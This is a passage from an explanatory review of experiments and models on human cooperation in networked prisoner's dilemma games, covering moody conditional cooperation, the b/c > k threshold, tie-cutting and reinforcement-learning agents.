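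Payoffs don't enter the moody rule either, so raising b would change what agents earn but not what they do, unless it also changed p, r or q. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory of how these probabilities depend on the payoffs, so their model can't predict whether a higher benefit would lead people to cooperate more.

Threshold rules are a counterexample to their further suggestion that networks may make no difference under any rule that ignores neighbours' payoffs. These rules use no payoff information, yet adding a sixth agent to a ring of five changes the outcome from full defection to half, and clustering can decide whether cooperation survives a shock. The network hardly matters under the moody rule because an agent's chance of cooperating changes gradually and only slightly with each neighbour's action. Under a threshold rule, one more defector may have no effect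 or may switch the agent's action, so it matters whether defectors are spread out or concentrated around the same agents.

Average behaviour may not show which kind of rule people follow. Spencer gave agents two thresholds, one for after they had cooperated and a higher one for after they had defected. Populations in which these thresholds varied between agents closely reproduced the average responses reported in experiments, except for the slight fall in cooperation among people who had just defected. The same averages could therefore come from people who all respond a little at random or from people with fixed thresholds that differ from person to person.

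In the second case, the effect of the network depends on the mix of thresholds. Spencer's standard agents needed 60% of their neighbours to cooperate to keep cooperating, and 90% to resume after defecting. Replacing a fifth of them with agents who needed 80% to keep cooperating and never resumed after defecting made the population fragile. In simulations with 200 agents, an initial shock of 30% then caused cooperation to collapse unless the clustering coefficient was above about 0.7. Adding enough forgiving agents instead made cooperation so robust that clustering no longer mattered.

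## Experiments with people on fixed networks

If people copy neighbours who earn more, a fixed network should sustain cooperation whenever b/c is high enough for the number of neighbours, but if they are moody conditional cooperators, the network should hardly matter. Several research teams have tested these predictions with people playing for money. Unless noted otherwise, participants didn't know who their neighbours were, chose one action per round to play against all of them, and then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

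### The first lattice experiments

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, recruited 400 students at three German universities. They played in groups of 16 for 25 rounds on a four-by-four grid with wrapped edges. Fifteen groups had fixed neighbours and ten had shuffled ones. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. These payoffs equal those of a donation game with b/c = 3, plus a constant.

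In an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, cooperation began at 70% with fixed neighbours and 71% with changing ones, then declined in both conditions. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between the two in any round.

They attributed this to spontaneous switching. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated defected in the next round 28% of the time (in only 45 cases), and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time (in 1,400 cases). In a simulation, agents chose at random 76% of the time at first and about 30% of the time by round 25, and otherwise copied their best-earning neighbour. The simulation reproduced the average level of cooperation, and fixing the neighbours made almost no difference. In their commentary *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), Helbing and Yu took the experiment to suggest that exploration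 prevents clusters from sustaining cooperation within the time an experiment allows.

"Random" here means any choice that copying the best earner can't explain. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues found a pattern in such choices. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13-by-13 wrapped grid with eight neighbours each, following Nowak and May's model closely. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was zero. The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

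Cooperation started above 50% and fell to a low, stable level after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% while neighbours were changing, then restarted at 32% with the new fixed neighbours and fell again. When Grujić and colleagues simulated agents who copied their best-earning neighbour on the same grid, cooperation ended at either zero or nearly 100%, unlike in the experiment.

Participants' choices depended on their own last action as well as their neighbours'. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more neighbours had cooperated. In the final part of the experiment, they did so more than half the time when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues named this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

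To check whether participants were responding to their neighbours, the researchers reassigned them to random positions in the data while keeping each person's sequence of actions intact. The link with neighbours' behaviour disappeared, so participants had been responding to their neighbours. This check can't confirm the "moody" part, that people's last action influences their next, because each person's sequence stays the same. Some of that effect would appear even without any such influence. For example, if half the participants cooperated 80% of the time and half 20%, whatever happened, people who had just cooperated would mostly belong to the first half. They would cooperate again 68% of the time, compared with 32% for people who had just defected.

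Participants differed a great deal. In the first part, 41 of the 169 always or mostly defected, 3 always or mostly cooperated, and the other 125 responded to their neighbours. By the final part, the numbers were 69, 9 and 91. Those who responded to their neighbours still showed the moody pattern. Simulations matched the actual spread of earnings only when they also included the steady defectors and cooperators.

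While neighbours were changing, the conditional cooperators in Madrid stopped rewarding cooperation. Grujić and colleagues concluded that conditional cooperation on the fixed grid was a form of direct reciprocity, which is pointless towards people who are no longer neighbours. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the German data and found no such change. Group size may explain the difference. In the German groups of 16, a current neighbour had a 27% chance of being a neighbour again in the next round, compared with 5% among the 169 players in Madrid. The students in Madrid had also just played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, while the German students with changing neighbours were new to the game.

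Suri and Watts (2011) ran an online public goods game, in which a contribution benefits everyone in the contributor's neighbourhood. They tried several networks in which each person had five neighbours. Fixed links didn't promote cooperation in this game either.

### 1,229 students on two networks

Groups of 16 or even 169 may be too small for stable clusters, and lattices have no hubs. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, addressed both concerns with 1,229 students from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. They placed 625 on a 25-by-25 wrapped grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs were again 7, 10, 0 and 0. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 with changing ones. If a student took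 longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose for them, usually by repeating their last action. The computer made about 10% of all choices.

With fixed neighbours, cooperation dropped quickly from about 60% to 40%, then fell slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were almost identical, as Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had predicted from simulations of moody agents. Cooperation was already low when neighbours began to change, and it stayed low. But these students had just watched cooperation decline, so the second part can't show how newcomers would have behaved with changing neighbours.

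The moody pattern appeared on both networks. The straight lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the students' responses give the following chances of cooperating in the next round.

| Student's last action | Grid: no neighbour cooperated | Grid: all cooperated | Varied network: no neighbour cooperated | Varied network: all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% | 48% | 60% |
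| Defected | 35% | 20% | 31% | 28% |

If we put these probabilities into the mean-field calculation for moody agents, cooperation settles at 37% on the grid and 39% on the varied network. The students' cooperation rate ended somewhat lower because a growing number of them rarely or never cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some conditional cooperators gave up and became defectors, a change that a model with fixed probabilities leaves out.

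Students could see their neighbours' earnings, but the payoff differences they saw didn't help to predict their next action. Average cooperation also didn't vary significantly with the number of neighbours, although few students had many neighbours.

However, the experiment didn't fully test whether hubs help cooperation. In the models where they do, hubs have high total earnings and their neighbours copy them. Each student saw a neighbour's earnings per link, scaled to the student's own number of neighbours, to hide how many links the neighbour had. A hub therefore didn't look richer than anyone else, so even students who wanted to copy the top earner would have had no special reason to copy a hub.

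### Rings on which cooperation lasted

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that earlier experimenters had chosen payoffs too low for the number of neighbours. They tested the condition b/c > k (the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating exceeds the number of neighbours), which theorists had derived for agents who copy successful neighbours. Each participant had a position on a ring and was linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points.

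In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale, in sessions of about eight, each played 50 rounds with two neighbours and b/c = 6. Cooperation showed no significant trend when positions were fixed, but declined when they changed every round. For a session of average size, the regression results imply about 76% cooperation over the last 25 rounds with fixed positions and 58% with changing ones.

For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online and tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. For the three combinations in which b/c is greater than k, they also ran a version in which players' positions changed. Each of the 12 conditions had four sessions of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

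| Condition | Trend in the second half | Cooperation in the final round, estimated from the regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions, b/c > k | Stable | 53% |
| Fixed positions, b/c ≤ k | Falling | 36% |
| Changing positions, b/c > k | Falling | 42% |

Initial cooperation did not differ significantly between these conditions. Clusters formed only when positions were fixed and b/c exceeded k, and assortment then averaged 0.142. When positions were fixed but b/c was at or below k, assortment was −0.009, not significantly different from zero.

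Spontaneous defection, by cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated, was also less common when b/c > k, at 5.1% compared with 14.1% in the other fixed conditions. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation at similar rates, 17.4% when b/c > k and 15.7% in the other fixed conditions. Rand and colleagues calculated that with a 5.1% rate of spontaneous switching, cooperation requires a b/c a little above 3 with two neighbours and about 5 with four. Their successful conditions met these requirements.

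Although cooperation lasted, cooperators did not clearly earn more than defectors. An assortment of 0.142 is low compared with the 1/(k − 1) implied by the derivation of b/c > k, which is 1 with two neighbours and 1/3 with four. At 0.142, a cooperator receives 0.142kb more than a defector on average but gives up kc, so it earns more only if b/c is above 7. The highest ratio in the experiment was 6. Consistent with this, defectors earned about 7 points more per round than cooperators when b/c > k, though the difference was not statistically significant. When b/c was at or below k, they earned 43 points more.

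The experiment also doesn't establish the exact threshold. All the ratios and degrees were even numbers, so a threshold of k + 1 would divide the nine combinations in the same way as k. The three successful combinations also had a higher average b/c than the other six. When Rand and colleagues controlled for this, the difference in final-round cooperation between the two groups was only just significant (P = 0.047).

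### Did the earlier experiments meet the condition?

The games in Madrid and Aragón were not donation games, so they have no single b/c. Rand and colleagues use a more general ratio from the same theory,

Q* = (P + S − R − T)/(R + S − P − T),

which equals b/c in a donation game. With T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, it is (−17)/(−3), or 5.67. The theory favours cooperation if Q* > k.

Most earlier experiments fell short by this measure. The two exceptions are the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues and the one in Kirchkamp and Nagel's *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments* (2007). The table also includes a 2007 experiment by Alessandra Cassar.

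| Experiment | b/c or Q* | Number of neighbours | Did participants see neighbours' earnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 5.67 | 8 | Yes |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 or 10 | Yes, but they didn't know the payoff rules |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 5.67 | 4, or 3.13 on average | Yes, per link |

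Rand and colleagues add that people can't copy their most successful neighbour if they can't see what their neighbours earn. The researchers therefore would not expect stable cooperation in such experiments even if b/c were greater than k. Kirchkamp and Nagel's participants had to work out the payoffs from the results of each round, which may have led them to experiment a lot.

Rand and colleagues object that the experiment in Aragón had only one session per network, and therefore only two independent observations. This objection is only partly convincing, because most of the 625 students on the grid barely influenced one another. When one neighbour changed action, a student's chance of cooperating shifted by only 3 or 4 percentage points. A single session could still be unusual in some way that affected everyone, but the two sessions gave nearly the same result.

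Their other objection is that high-school students may experiment more, and the fitted lines support it. Students who had cooperated, and whose neighbours had all cooperated, defected in the next round about 42% of the time, compared with 5.1% in Rand and colleagues' successful conditions. Choosing at random in 84% of revisions would produce the same rate of switching. With four neighbours, theory requires a b/c above 10 even when only half of all revisions are random, so it would not predict lasting cooperation at 5.67.

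This defence makes the condition less useful, though. If b/c > k holds only when people rarely switch at random, then to predict what will happen we need to know how often they will do so, as well as the payoffs and the number of neighbours. How often they switch may in turn depend on how well cooperation is going. Rand and colleagues suggest that the German students switched so often because they correctly judged the game to be unfavourable to cooperation. Infrequent defection among cooperators could then be partly a result of stable cooperation as well as a cause of it.

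The shuffled controls don't identify the mechanism either, because shuffling also ends relationships. Rand and colleagues reply that participants with b/c at or below k also had lasting relationships, yet their cooperation declined. This shows that repetition alone isn't enough, but reciprocity could still explain the results if it works better when benefits are high and neighbours are few.

### Later tests near the threshold

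Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, also found that fixed links can greatly increase cooperation. Students at two Chinese universities played 50 rounds. The median participant cooperated in 38% of rounds with two fixed neighbours on a ring, 9% with four fixed neighbours, and 4% when neighbours changed every round. On the ring with two neighbours, cooperation rose slowly after the first ten rounds, and people who cooperated more also earned more. Letting participants pay 1 point to take 4 from a neighbour didn't increase cooperation, and it cut the median payoff per round from 1.52 to 0.58.

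Li and colleagues present the effect of fixed links as confirmation of Rand and colleagues' results, but the payoffs in Li and colleagues' experiment don't quite satisfy the condition b/c > k. Cooperating took 1 from the player and gave the partner 3, while defecting gave the player 1 and took 1 from the partner. Someone who cooperated instead of defecting therefore gave up 2 and made the partner 4 better off, so the effective b/c was 2, the same as the number of neighbours, k.

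Fixed links clearly helped, but the result doesn't confirm the threshold. Li and colleagues ran only two sessions of each treatment. They also don't specify whether participants made one choice for both neighbours or a separate choice for each. If the choices were separate, ordinary direct reciprocity would be a likely explanation of the result.

Grujić and Lenaerts chose b/c = 5 so that their four-by-four grid would satisfy the condition. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation, but it began at about 50% and fell to between 30% and 40%, whether or not participants could see their neighbours' earnings. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in both treatments. Grujić and Lenaerts concluded that the condition may need revision.

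But the exact threshold for a grid this small is τ = 7, so a ratio of 5 is too low. In Rand and colleagues' successful online conditions, the ratios were above the exact thresholds. With 24 people on a ring, the threshold is 2.2 for two neighbours, where they used ratios of 4 or 6, and 5.5 for four neighbours, where they used 6. The failure on the small grid is therefore consistent with the exact theory, but it shows that comparing b/c with k can mislead experimenters who work with small groups.

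### Breaking even without imitation

The same threshold could arise among people who never compare themselves with their neighbours. Someone with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, earns mb − kc by cooperating. If m > kc/b, this is more than the zero that everyone earns under mutual defection. When b > kc, one cooperating neighbour is enough to meet this condition. The table gives the number of cooperating neighbours needed to meet it in each of Rand and colleagues' online conditions.

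| | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four neighbours | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Six neighbours | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The three combinations in which one neighbour is enough are exactly those in which b/c > k. Rand and colleagues point out that this condition may therefore also matter to conditional cooperators who keep cooperating as long as it leaves them no worse off than mutual defection. Learners who seek a satisfactory payoff rather than the highest possible one could behave similarly.

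Such people would also form clusters. When b > kc, two neighbouring cooperators both come out ahead even if everyone around them defects, while an isolated cooperator loses money and stops cooperating. Cooperators would then tend to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, so we can't tell from the observed assortment whether people were imitating their neighbours or cooperating as long as they broke even. The earnings fit the break-even rule slightly better, because a cooperator who is content with a positive payoff has no reason to switch when a defector earns a little more.

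However, the break-even rule, taken literally, fails in other experiments. In Madrid and Aragón, mutual defection paid zero and a cooperator could never earn less than that. Everyone who followed the rule would have kept cooperating, yet cooperation collapsed. Cooperation also fell in Grujić and Lenaerts's game, where mutual defection paid 4 points per round and a cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour earned 5. If people care about breaking even, they must also care about something else, such as how much more a defector would have earned.

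A direct test of imitation would repeat Rand and colleagues' two-neighbour ring with b/c = 6 but hide the neighbours' earnings. Participants could then no longer copy the top earner, but they could still tell whether cooperation was earning them more than it cost. Stable cooperation would count against imitation as the explanation. Grujić and Lenaerts hid earnings in one of their treatments, but cooperation declined with and without the information, so the comparison can't show what sustains cooperation where it lasts.

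### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

Kirchkamp and Nagel estimated the parameters of a learning model from their participants' choices and concluded that simple imitation may be negligible. Grujić and Lenaerts report that Kirchkamp and Nagel also compared people who saw each neighbour's payoff with people who saw only the average payoffs of the cooperators and defectors around them, and found no difference. But both groups could tell which action was paying better, so the comparison is little help in predicting what people do without that information.

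Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, pooled the data on fixed lattices from Germany, Madrid and Aragón, covering 1,034 people. In each experiment, between 63% and 76% of actions matched what the best earner in the neighbourhood had done in the previous round. These matches are weak evidence of imitation, because there are only two actions and most people defect most of the time. When Grujić and colleagues randomly reassigned participants' positions in the data, they found about as many matches.

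They also tested the Fermi rule, which seemed to fit the German data well. People were more likely to switch when a neighbour who had taken the other action had earned more than they had. But this gap in earnings also depends on how many neighbours cooperated. With the German payoffs, a cooperator earns €0.90 if three neighbours cooperated and €0.30 if one did, which is €0.10 or €0.70 less than a defector who earned €1.00. The cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour is also more likely to defect under the moody rule, which ignores payoffs.

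To separate the two explanations, Grujić and colleagues compared only people with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Among them, the size of the payoff gap made almost no difference. In simulations, moody agents produced the apparent Fermi pattern, but agents following the Fermi rule didn't produce the moody pattern. This is the best evidence that participants in these experiments responded mainly to actions rather than earnings. They may not have consciously followed the moody rule, since learning from one's own rewards can produce the same pattern. The analysis also included no games in which cooperation lasted, so it can't rule out imitation in Rand and colleagues' experiments.

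Grujić and Lenaerts hid neighbours' earnings from one group of participants. People in both groups were more likely to switch when a neighbour had earned much more than they had. In the group that couldn't see earnings, this effect can't be imitation, and it is what the pooled analysis would lead us to expect. But the relationship was stronger among people who could see earnings. The regression estimates a 29% chance of switching in both groups when there was no gap in earnings. With a gap of 10 points, the chance rises to 35% for people who couldn't see earnings and 44% for those who could.

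The two groups played the same game and differed only in what they saw, so comparing them gives better evidence that people respond to earnings than any correlation within a single group. The statistical certainty is weaker than it looks, however, because Grujić and Lenaerts treated every decision as a separate data point, even though each person made 50 decisions, people in the same session influenced one another, and there were only nine sessions. They also note that a large payoff gap could provoke an emotional reaction, so people who switched weren't necessarily trying to copy success.

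Seeing neighbours' earnings did not increase cooperation in this experiment. Defectors usually earned more, so people who copied successful neighbours mostly copied defection. The regression implies that, averaged over the game, people cooperated in about 33% of rounds when they could see their neighbours' earnings and 40% when they could not. However, the distributions of cooperation across individuals did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

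## Experiments in which people answer each neighbour or cut ties

In most of the experiments on fixed networks, a participant who stopped helping one defector had to stop helping every other neighbour too. Some experimenters have removed this constraint by letting people choose a separate action for each neighbour, and others by letting them end individual relationships.

### A separate choice for each neighbour

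Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, compared people who chose separately for each neighbour with people who made a single choice for all of them. The networks were clustered or random, and their links were either fixed or changeable by participants. Northwestern University's summary reports that when people could choose separately for each neighbour, they cooperated as much on fixed networks as on changeable ones. Fixed networks may therefore hinder cooperation mainly because people usually can't respond to neighbours individually, rather than because they can't replace them.

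A press release from Ohio State University, apparently about the same experiment, describes 16-round games with about 25 players, in which a player could pay 50 units to give a partner 100. That makes b/c 2, too low to satisfy b/c > k on any of the rings where Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested single-action play. The paper's abstract gives a total of 2,675 participants, while the press release gives 810 people, some of whom played in several games.

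People find it harder to sustain cooperation with several partners than with one, even when they choose separately for each. Fehl (2011), in *Experimental and theoretical investigations of the emergence and sustenance of prosocial behavior*, had 200 students in Göttingen play 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Half had one partner, and the other half had three and chose separately for each. Two cooperators gained €0.25 each and two defectors gained nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector gained €0.40 and the cooperator lost €0.10. Students with one partner cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 55% for those with three.

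Crosstalk between relationships could produce such a drop, but Fehl thinks it more likely that a secure income from one good partner tempted people to exploit another. Students with three partners cooperated 71% of the time in their most cooperative relationship, about the same as students with only one partner, but 57% and 37% in the other two. However, ranking any three relationships by cooperation produces a spread like this. Having three partners probably reduced cooperation even in the best relationship, because otherwise the best of three should have been well above the average for a single partner.

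In both treatments, the students' responses resembled generous tit-for-tat. After defecting against a partner who had cooperated, most of them cooperated in the next round. In the Madrid and Aragón experiments, where each person chose one action for all neighbours, people who had just defected seldom cooperated, however many of their neighbours had cooperated. This moody pattern may therefore depend partly on having to treat all neighbours alike, although the games also differed in their payoffs and number of neighbours.

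People may also help particular partners even when they cannot repay those who help them. In *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (Wardil and Hauert, 2016), sessions of about 30 people started with no links. In each of 60 rounds, participants could make up to two changes to the list of people they were helping. Helping someone cost 1 token per round and gave the recipient 2. By the end, participants who could see who was helping them gave to 69% of the others, and those who could not gave to 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

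Direct reciprocity thus added little, but participants in both treatments could see how generous others were, so they could still reward generosity towards third parties. They also tended to start helping people who earned less than they did and to stop helping people who earned more. A concern for equal payoffs may explain some of the giving that theorists would otherwise attribute to reciprocity.

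### Using pairwise games to protect a group contribution

In a public goods game, people can't withhold their contribution from one free rider without withholding it from everyone. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) tested whether separate pairwise games could make up for this. They recruited 646 people online for 16 sessions, averaging 39 people each. Every session had 20 rounds, and each round had two stages.

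1. Each participant received 20 units and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among everyone in the session.
2. Participants sat on a ring and played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of their two neighbours. They could pay 6 units to give a neighbour 18, and could treat the two neighbours differently.

Before the second stage, participants in half the sessions learned how much each neighbour had put into the pool. Participants contributed an average of 14.5 units in these sessions and 8.8 in the sessions without this information. Contributions held steady with the information but fell by about a third of a unit per round without it.

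The information hardly changed how much people cooperated in the pairwise games, which was 58% with it and 61% without it. It changed whom they cooperated with. The regression for the informed sessions gives these chances of cooperating with a neighbour:

| Neighbour's last action in the pairwise game | Neighbour contributed less than the participant | Neighbour contributed at least as much |
|---|---|---|
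| Defected | 23% | 32% |
| Cooperated | 59% | 85% |

Participants mainly withheld help from low contributors. They didn't help high contributors significantly more than participants in the uninformed sessions helped their neighbours. Low contributors put in about 2 more units in the next round when both neighbours defected against them, but defection by only one neighbour had no effect.

In the regressions, each extra unit in the pool raised a neighbour's chance of cooperating by about 1.9 percentage points. Since help was worth 18 units, we estimate that the contributor got back about 0.34 units from each neighbour, or 0.68 from both. The pool itself returned another 0.05 in a group of 39. Contributing 1 unit thus brought back about 0.7, so a selfish player could still gain in the short run by contributing less. The pairwise games greatly reduced the loss from contributing, but something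 else must also have kept contributions up. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people wanted others to see them as cooperators.

They then ran a version with 1,000 people, each of whom had a single partner in the pairwise game. Everyone now saw one other person's contribution, but in the control condition that person was not their partner. Contributions again held steady when people saw their partner's contribution and declined when they saw someone else's. Seeing another person's contribution therefore sustained giving only when participants could respond to that person.

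### Cutting a tie as a punishment

An agent that must make one choice for all its neighbours can still punish a single defector by cutting that tie. The other neighbours lose nothing, so they have no reason to retaliate. BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, similarly lets a program refuse to upload to a particular peer. In a donation game, cutting the tie has the same immediate effect on both payoffs as defecting against that neighbour, because both players get zero whether they defect against each other or have no link. Cutting the tie also frees the agent to find a better partner, but it frees the defector to find a new victim. Some theorists have therefore predicted that people should keep their links to known defectors and defect against them.

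Fehl tested this prediction with van der Post and Semmann in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social structure promotes human cooperation* (2011), a chapter of Fehl's thesis. They divided 200 students into groups of ten, gave each student three partners, and let them choose separately whether to cooperate with each one. The payoffs were the same as before. In half the groups, either partner could end a link after any round, and both then received new partners at random from those who were looking for one. Students ended 51% of links after the first round and 11% after the last. The odds of ending a link were about 32 times as high when the partner had just defected, contrary to the prediction.

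Students who could cut ties cooperated about 73% of the time, judging by the reported numbers of cooperative and uncooperative links. Students in the groups with fixed links cooperated about 55% of the time, judging by their earnings. (Fehl puts average cooperation in the fixed groups at 48%, but that is also the first-round figure and is too low to produce the reported earnings.) Students in both conditions could treat each partner differently, so the ability to cut ties increased cooperation beyond what separate choices achieved. This conflicts with the finding by Melamed and colleagues that cooperation is just as high in fixed networks when people can choose separately for each neighbour. The two experiments used different payoffs and group sizes, and neither shows which difference matters.

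### When people prefer not to cut

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let participants choose whom to approach and whom to drop. Either person could end a link, but a new link required both to agree. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds online, and each player began with five partners. Players chose one action per round for all their partners and could see what everyone else had done in the previous five rounds.

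Cooperation declined on the fixed networks. When players could change partners at least every three rounds, it stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then dropped sharply near the end. But players rarely punished defectors by cutting ties. Only 10% of the changes they made were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40% of proposals from defectors.

Players with a limited number of changes did better by adding a cooperator than by dropping a defector, because a cooperator gained 4 points from a cooperating partner and lost only 1 to a defecting one. Defectors earned 7 points from a cooperator and 1 from each other, so they had no reason to drop anyone. In some conditions, nearly everyone had a link to everyone else by round 4. When a few players later defected, cooperators responded by defecting against everyone instead of cutting ties, and cooperation collapsed.

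Wang and colleagues then raised the loss from cooperating with a defector to 5 points and made each player lose 1 point when both defected, so dropping a defector was worth more than adding a cooperator. The share of deletions rose to 22%, and in seven of the nine games with changeable links, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Adding a constant to every payoff usually doesn't change a game, but it does when players can leave, because they then compare each payoff with the zero they would earn without the link.

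This second set of experiments had only 12 games, including the fixed controls. The players were also unusually experienced, as 108 people filled the 2,256 places in all 94 games, an average of about 21 games each. Wang and colleagues adjusted for experience in their analysis, but newcomers might have taken longer to learn that cooperating attracts partners.

### How often links need to change

Earlier experiments suggested that links must change quickly for cooperation to last. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation stayed high when participants could update their links frequently. It declined when links were fixed, when the experimenters shuffled them, and when participants could update them only occasionally. Participants tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

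Wang and colleagues found no such threshold. One change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes raised it further, but by smaller amounts. They attribute the difference to their participants' greater control. In the 2011 experiment, participants were given chances to make or break links with randomly chosen people, and they couldn't refuse a link that someone else proposed.

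Cooperation can also suffer when ties change too fast. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports on a 2013 study of 1,529 people in 90 networks, in which cooperation was highest when ties changed at an intermediate rate. When ties changed too slowly, people chose to have many of them, even to defectors. Wardil and Hauert point out that participants could add ties without the other person's consent. This may explain why faster change didn't always help, since a defector who lost one partner could then form a tie with someone who would have refused.

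### Threat or sorting?

Letting people change their links could increase cooperation because they expect to lose partners if they defect. It could also increase cooperation by bringing cooperators together, who then keep cooperating because their neighbours do.

In Fehl's experiment, 60% of first-round choices were cooperative when players could break links, compared with 48% when links were fixed. This gap of 11 percentage points grew to an average of about 18 over the whole game. Sorting can't explain the first-round gap, because no links had changed yet. Fear of losing partners might explain it, but so might reassurance, since cooperating is less risky when you can leave a partner who exploits you.

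Cooperation stayed high for several rounds in Wang and colleagues' densest networks, which is also evidence against sorting as the whole explanation. When everyone is linked to everyone else, cooperators can't have more cooperative neighbours than defectors do. Clustering and imitation are unlikely to explain the result either, because the general ratio Q* is 2.2 for the original payoffs, far below the number of neighbours. Since players rarely cut ties, they may have cooperated mainly to gain partners. Cooperators refused about 60% of defectors' proposals, which punishes individual defectors as precisely as ending a link does.

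Other experiments also suggest that people cooperate to keep or attract partners. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, an experiment with 1,080 participants, people cooperated more with wealthier partners to keep those valuable connections. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that when links were easy to change, people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, although defection still spread. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), people in Rand, Arbesman and Christakis's experiment who had refused to donate became twice as willing to cooperate after others excluded them. Exclusion may not have caused all of that change, because people who start by defecting can only become more cooperative.

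Sorting also occurs. Fehl gave each student a score for how often their partners were also partners of each other, counting only links that had lasted more than one round. The average was 11.0, compared with 7.4 in simulations where people broke links at random at the same rate, and the more cooperative students had higher scores. The students couldn't see who their partners' partners were, so they can't have planned these clusters. But Fehl acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the clusters increased cooperation or merely gathered people who would have cooperated anyway. Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020), in *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, found that people also prefer new partners who resemble them, which increases clustering.

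*Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* compared people with prosocial preferences, who value others' payoffs, with egoists. Letting players change their links increased cooperation among prosocial people but not significantly among egoists. If the threat of losing partners were enough to make people cooperate, egoists should have cooperated more too. The threat may work mainly on people already inclined to cooperate, or these people may benefit more from finding one another.

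Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, gave people some links they could change and some they couldn't. Being able to change some links increased cooperation on the fixed ones as well. If people choose separately for each neighbour, fear of losing that neighbour can't explain the increase, since fixed links can't be cut, but it can if they make one choice for everyone, because cooperating to keep one partner also helps the rest.

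People can respond selectively only if they know who has defected, but they don't need to know how others have treated third parties. BIFI's *Dynamic Networks and Reputation* concludes from experiments on changeable networks that reputation is what really fosters cooperation. But Melamed, Harrell and Simpson found high cooperation without information about reputation, and so did Fehl, in an experiment where students saw only how their partners had treated them. Reputation may still help people choose new partners.

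In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, people could move to other places on a partly empty grid, but this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds as the cooperators at their edges stopped tolerating defectors. Moving away from a defector on a grid can mean leaving cooperative neighbours too, so it is a much less precise response than cutting one tie.

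A cleaner test would separate the threat of losing partners from the sorting of cooperators together. Experimenters could tell some groups that they will be able to cut ties from round 10, and tell others that their links are permanent. Any difference between these groups before round 10 would have to come from anticipation. In other groups, the experimenters could quietly rearrange the links so that people who had cooperated became neighbours, which would produce sorting without a threat. To distinguish the fear of being dropped from the reassurance of being able to leave, they could let only some participants cut ties. The rest could still lose partners but could not leave them.

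## Agents that learn from their own rewards

In the simulations described so far, moody conditional cooperators follow a rule that researchers wrote. An agent that learns only from its own rewards might come to behave the same way.

### The Bush-Mosteller model

The best-known model of this kind takes its name from Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, who published a book on the mathematics of learning in 1955. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, use a version in which each agent has a single number, w, its chance of cooperating in the next round. After each round, the agent compares its average payoff per neighbour, π, with a fixed aspiration level, A. The comparison gives a stimulus

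s = tanh[β(π − A)],

where β sets how sensitive the agent is to its payoff and the function tanh keeps s between −1 and 1. If the payoff is above the aspiration level, s is positive and the agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action. If the payoff is below it, the agent becomes less likely to do so.

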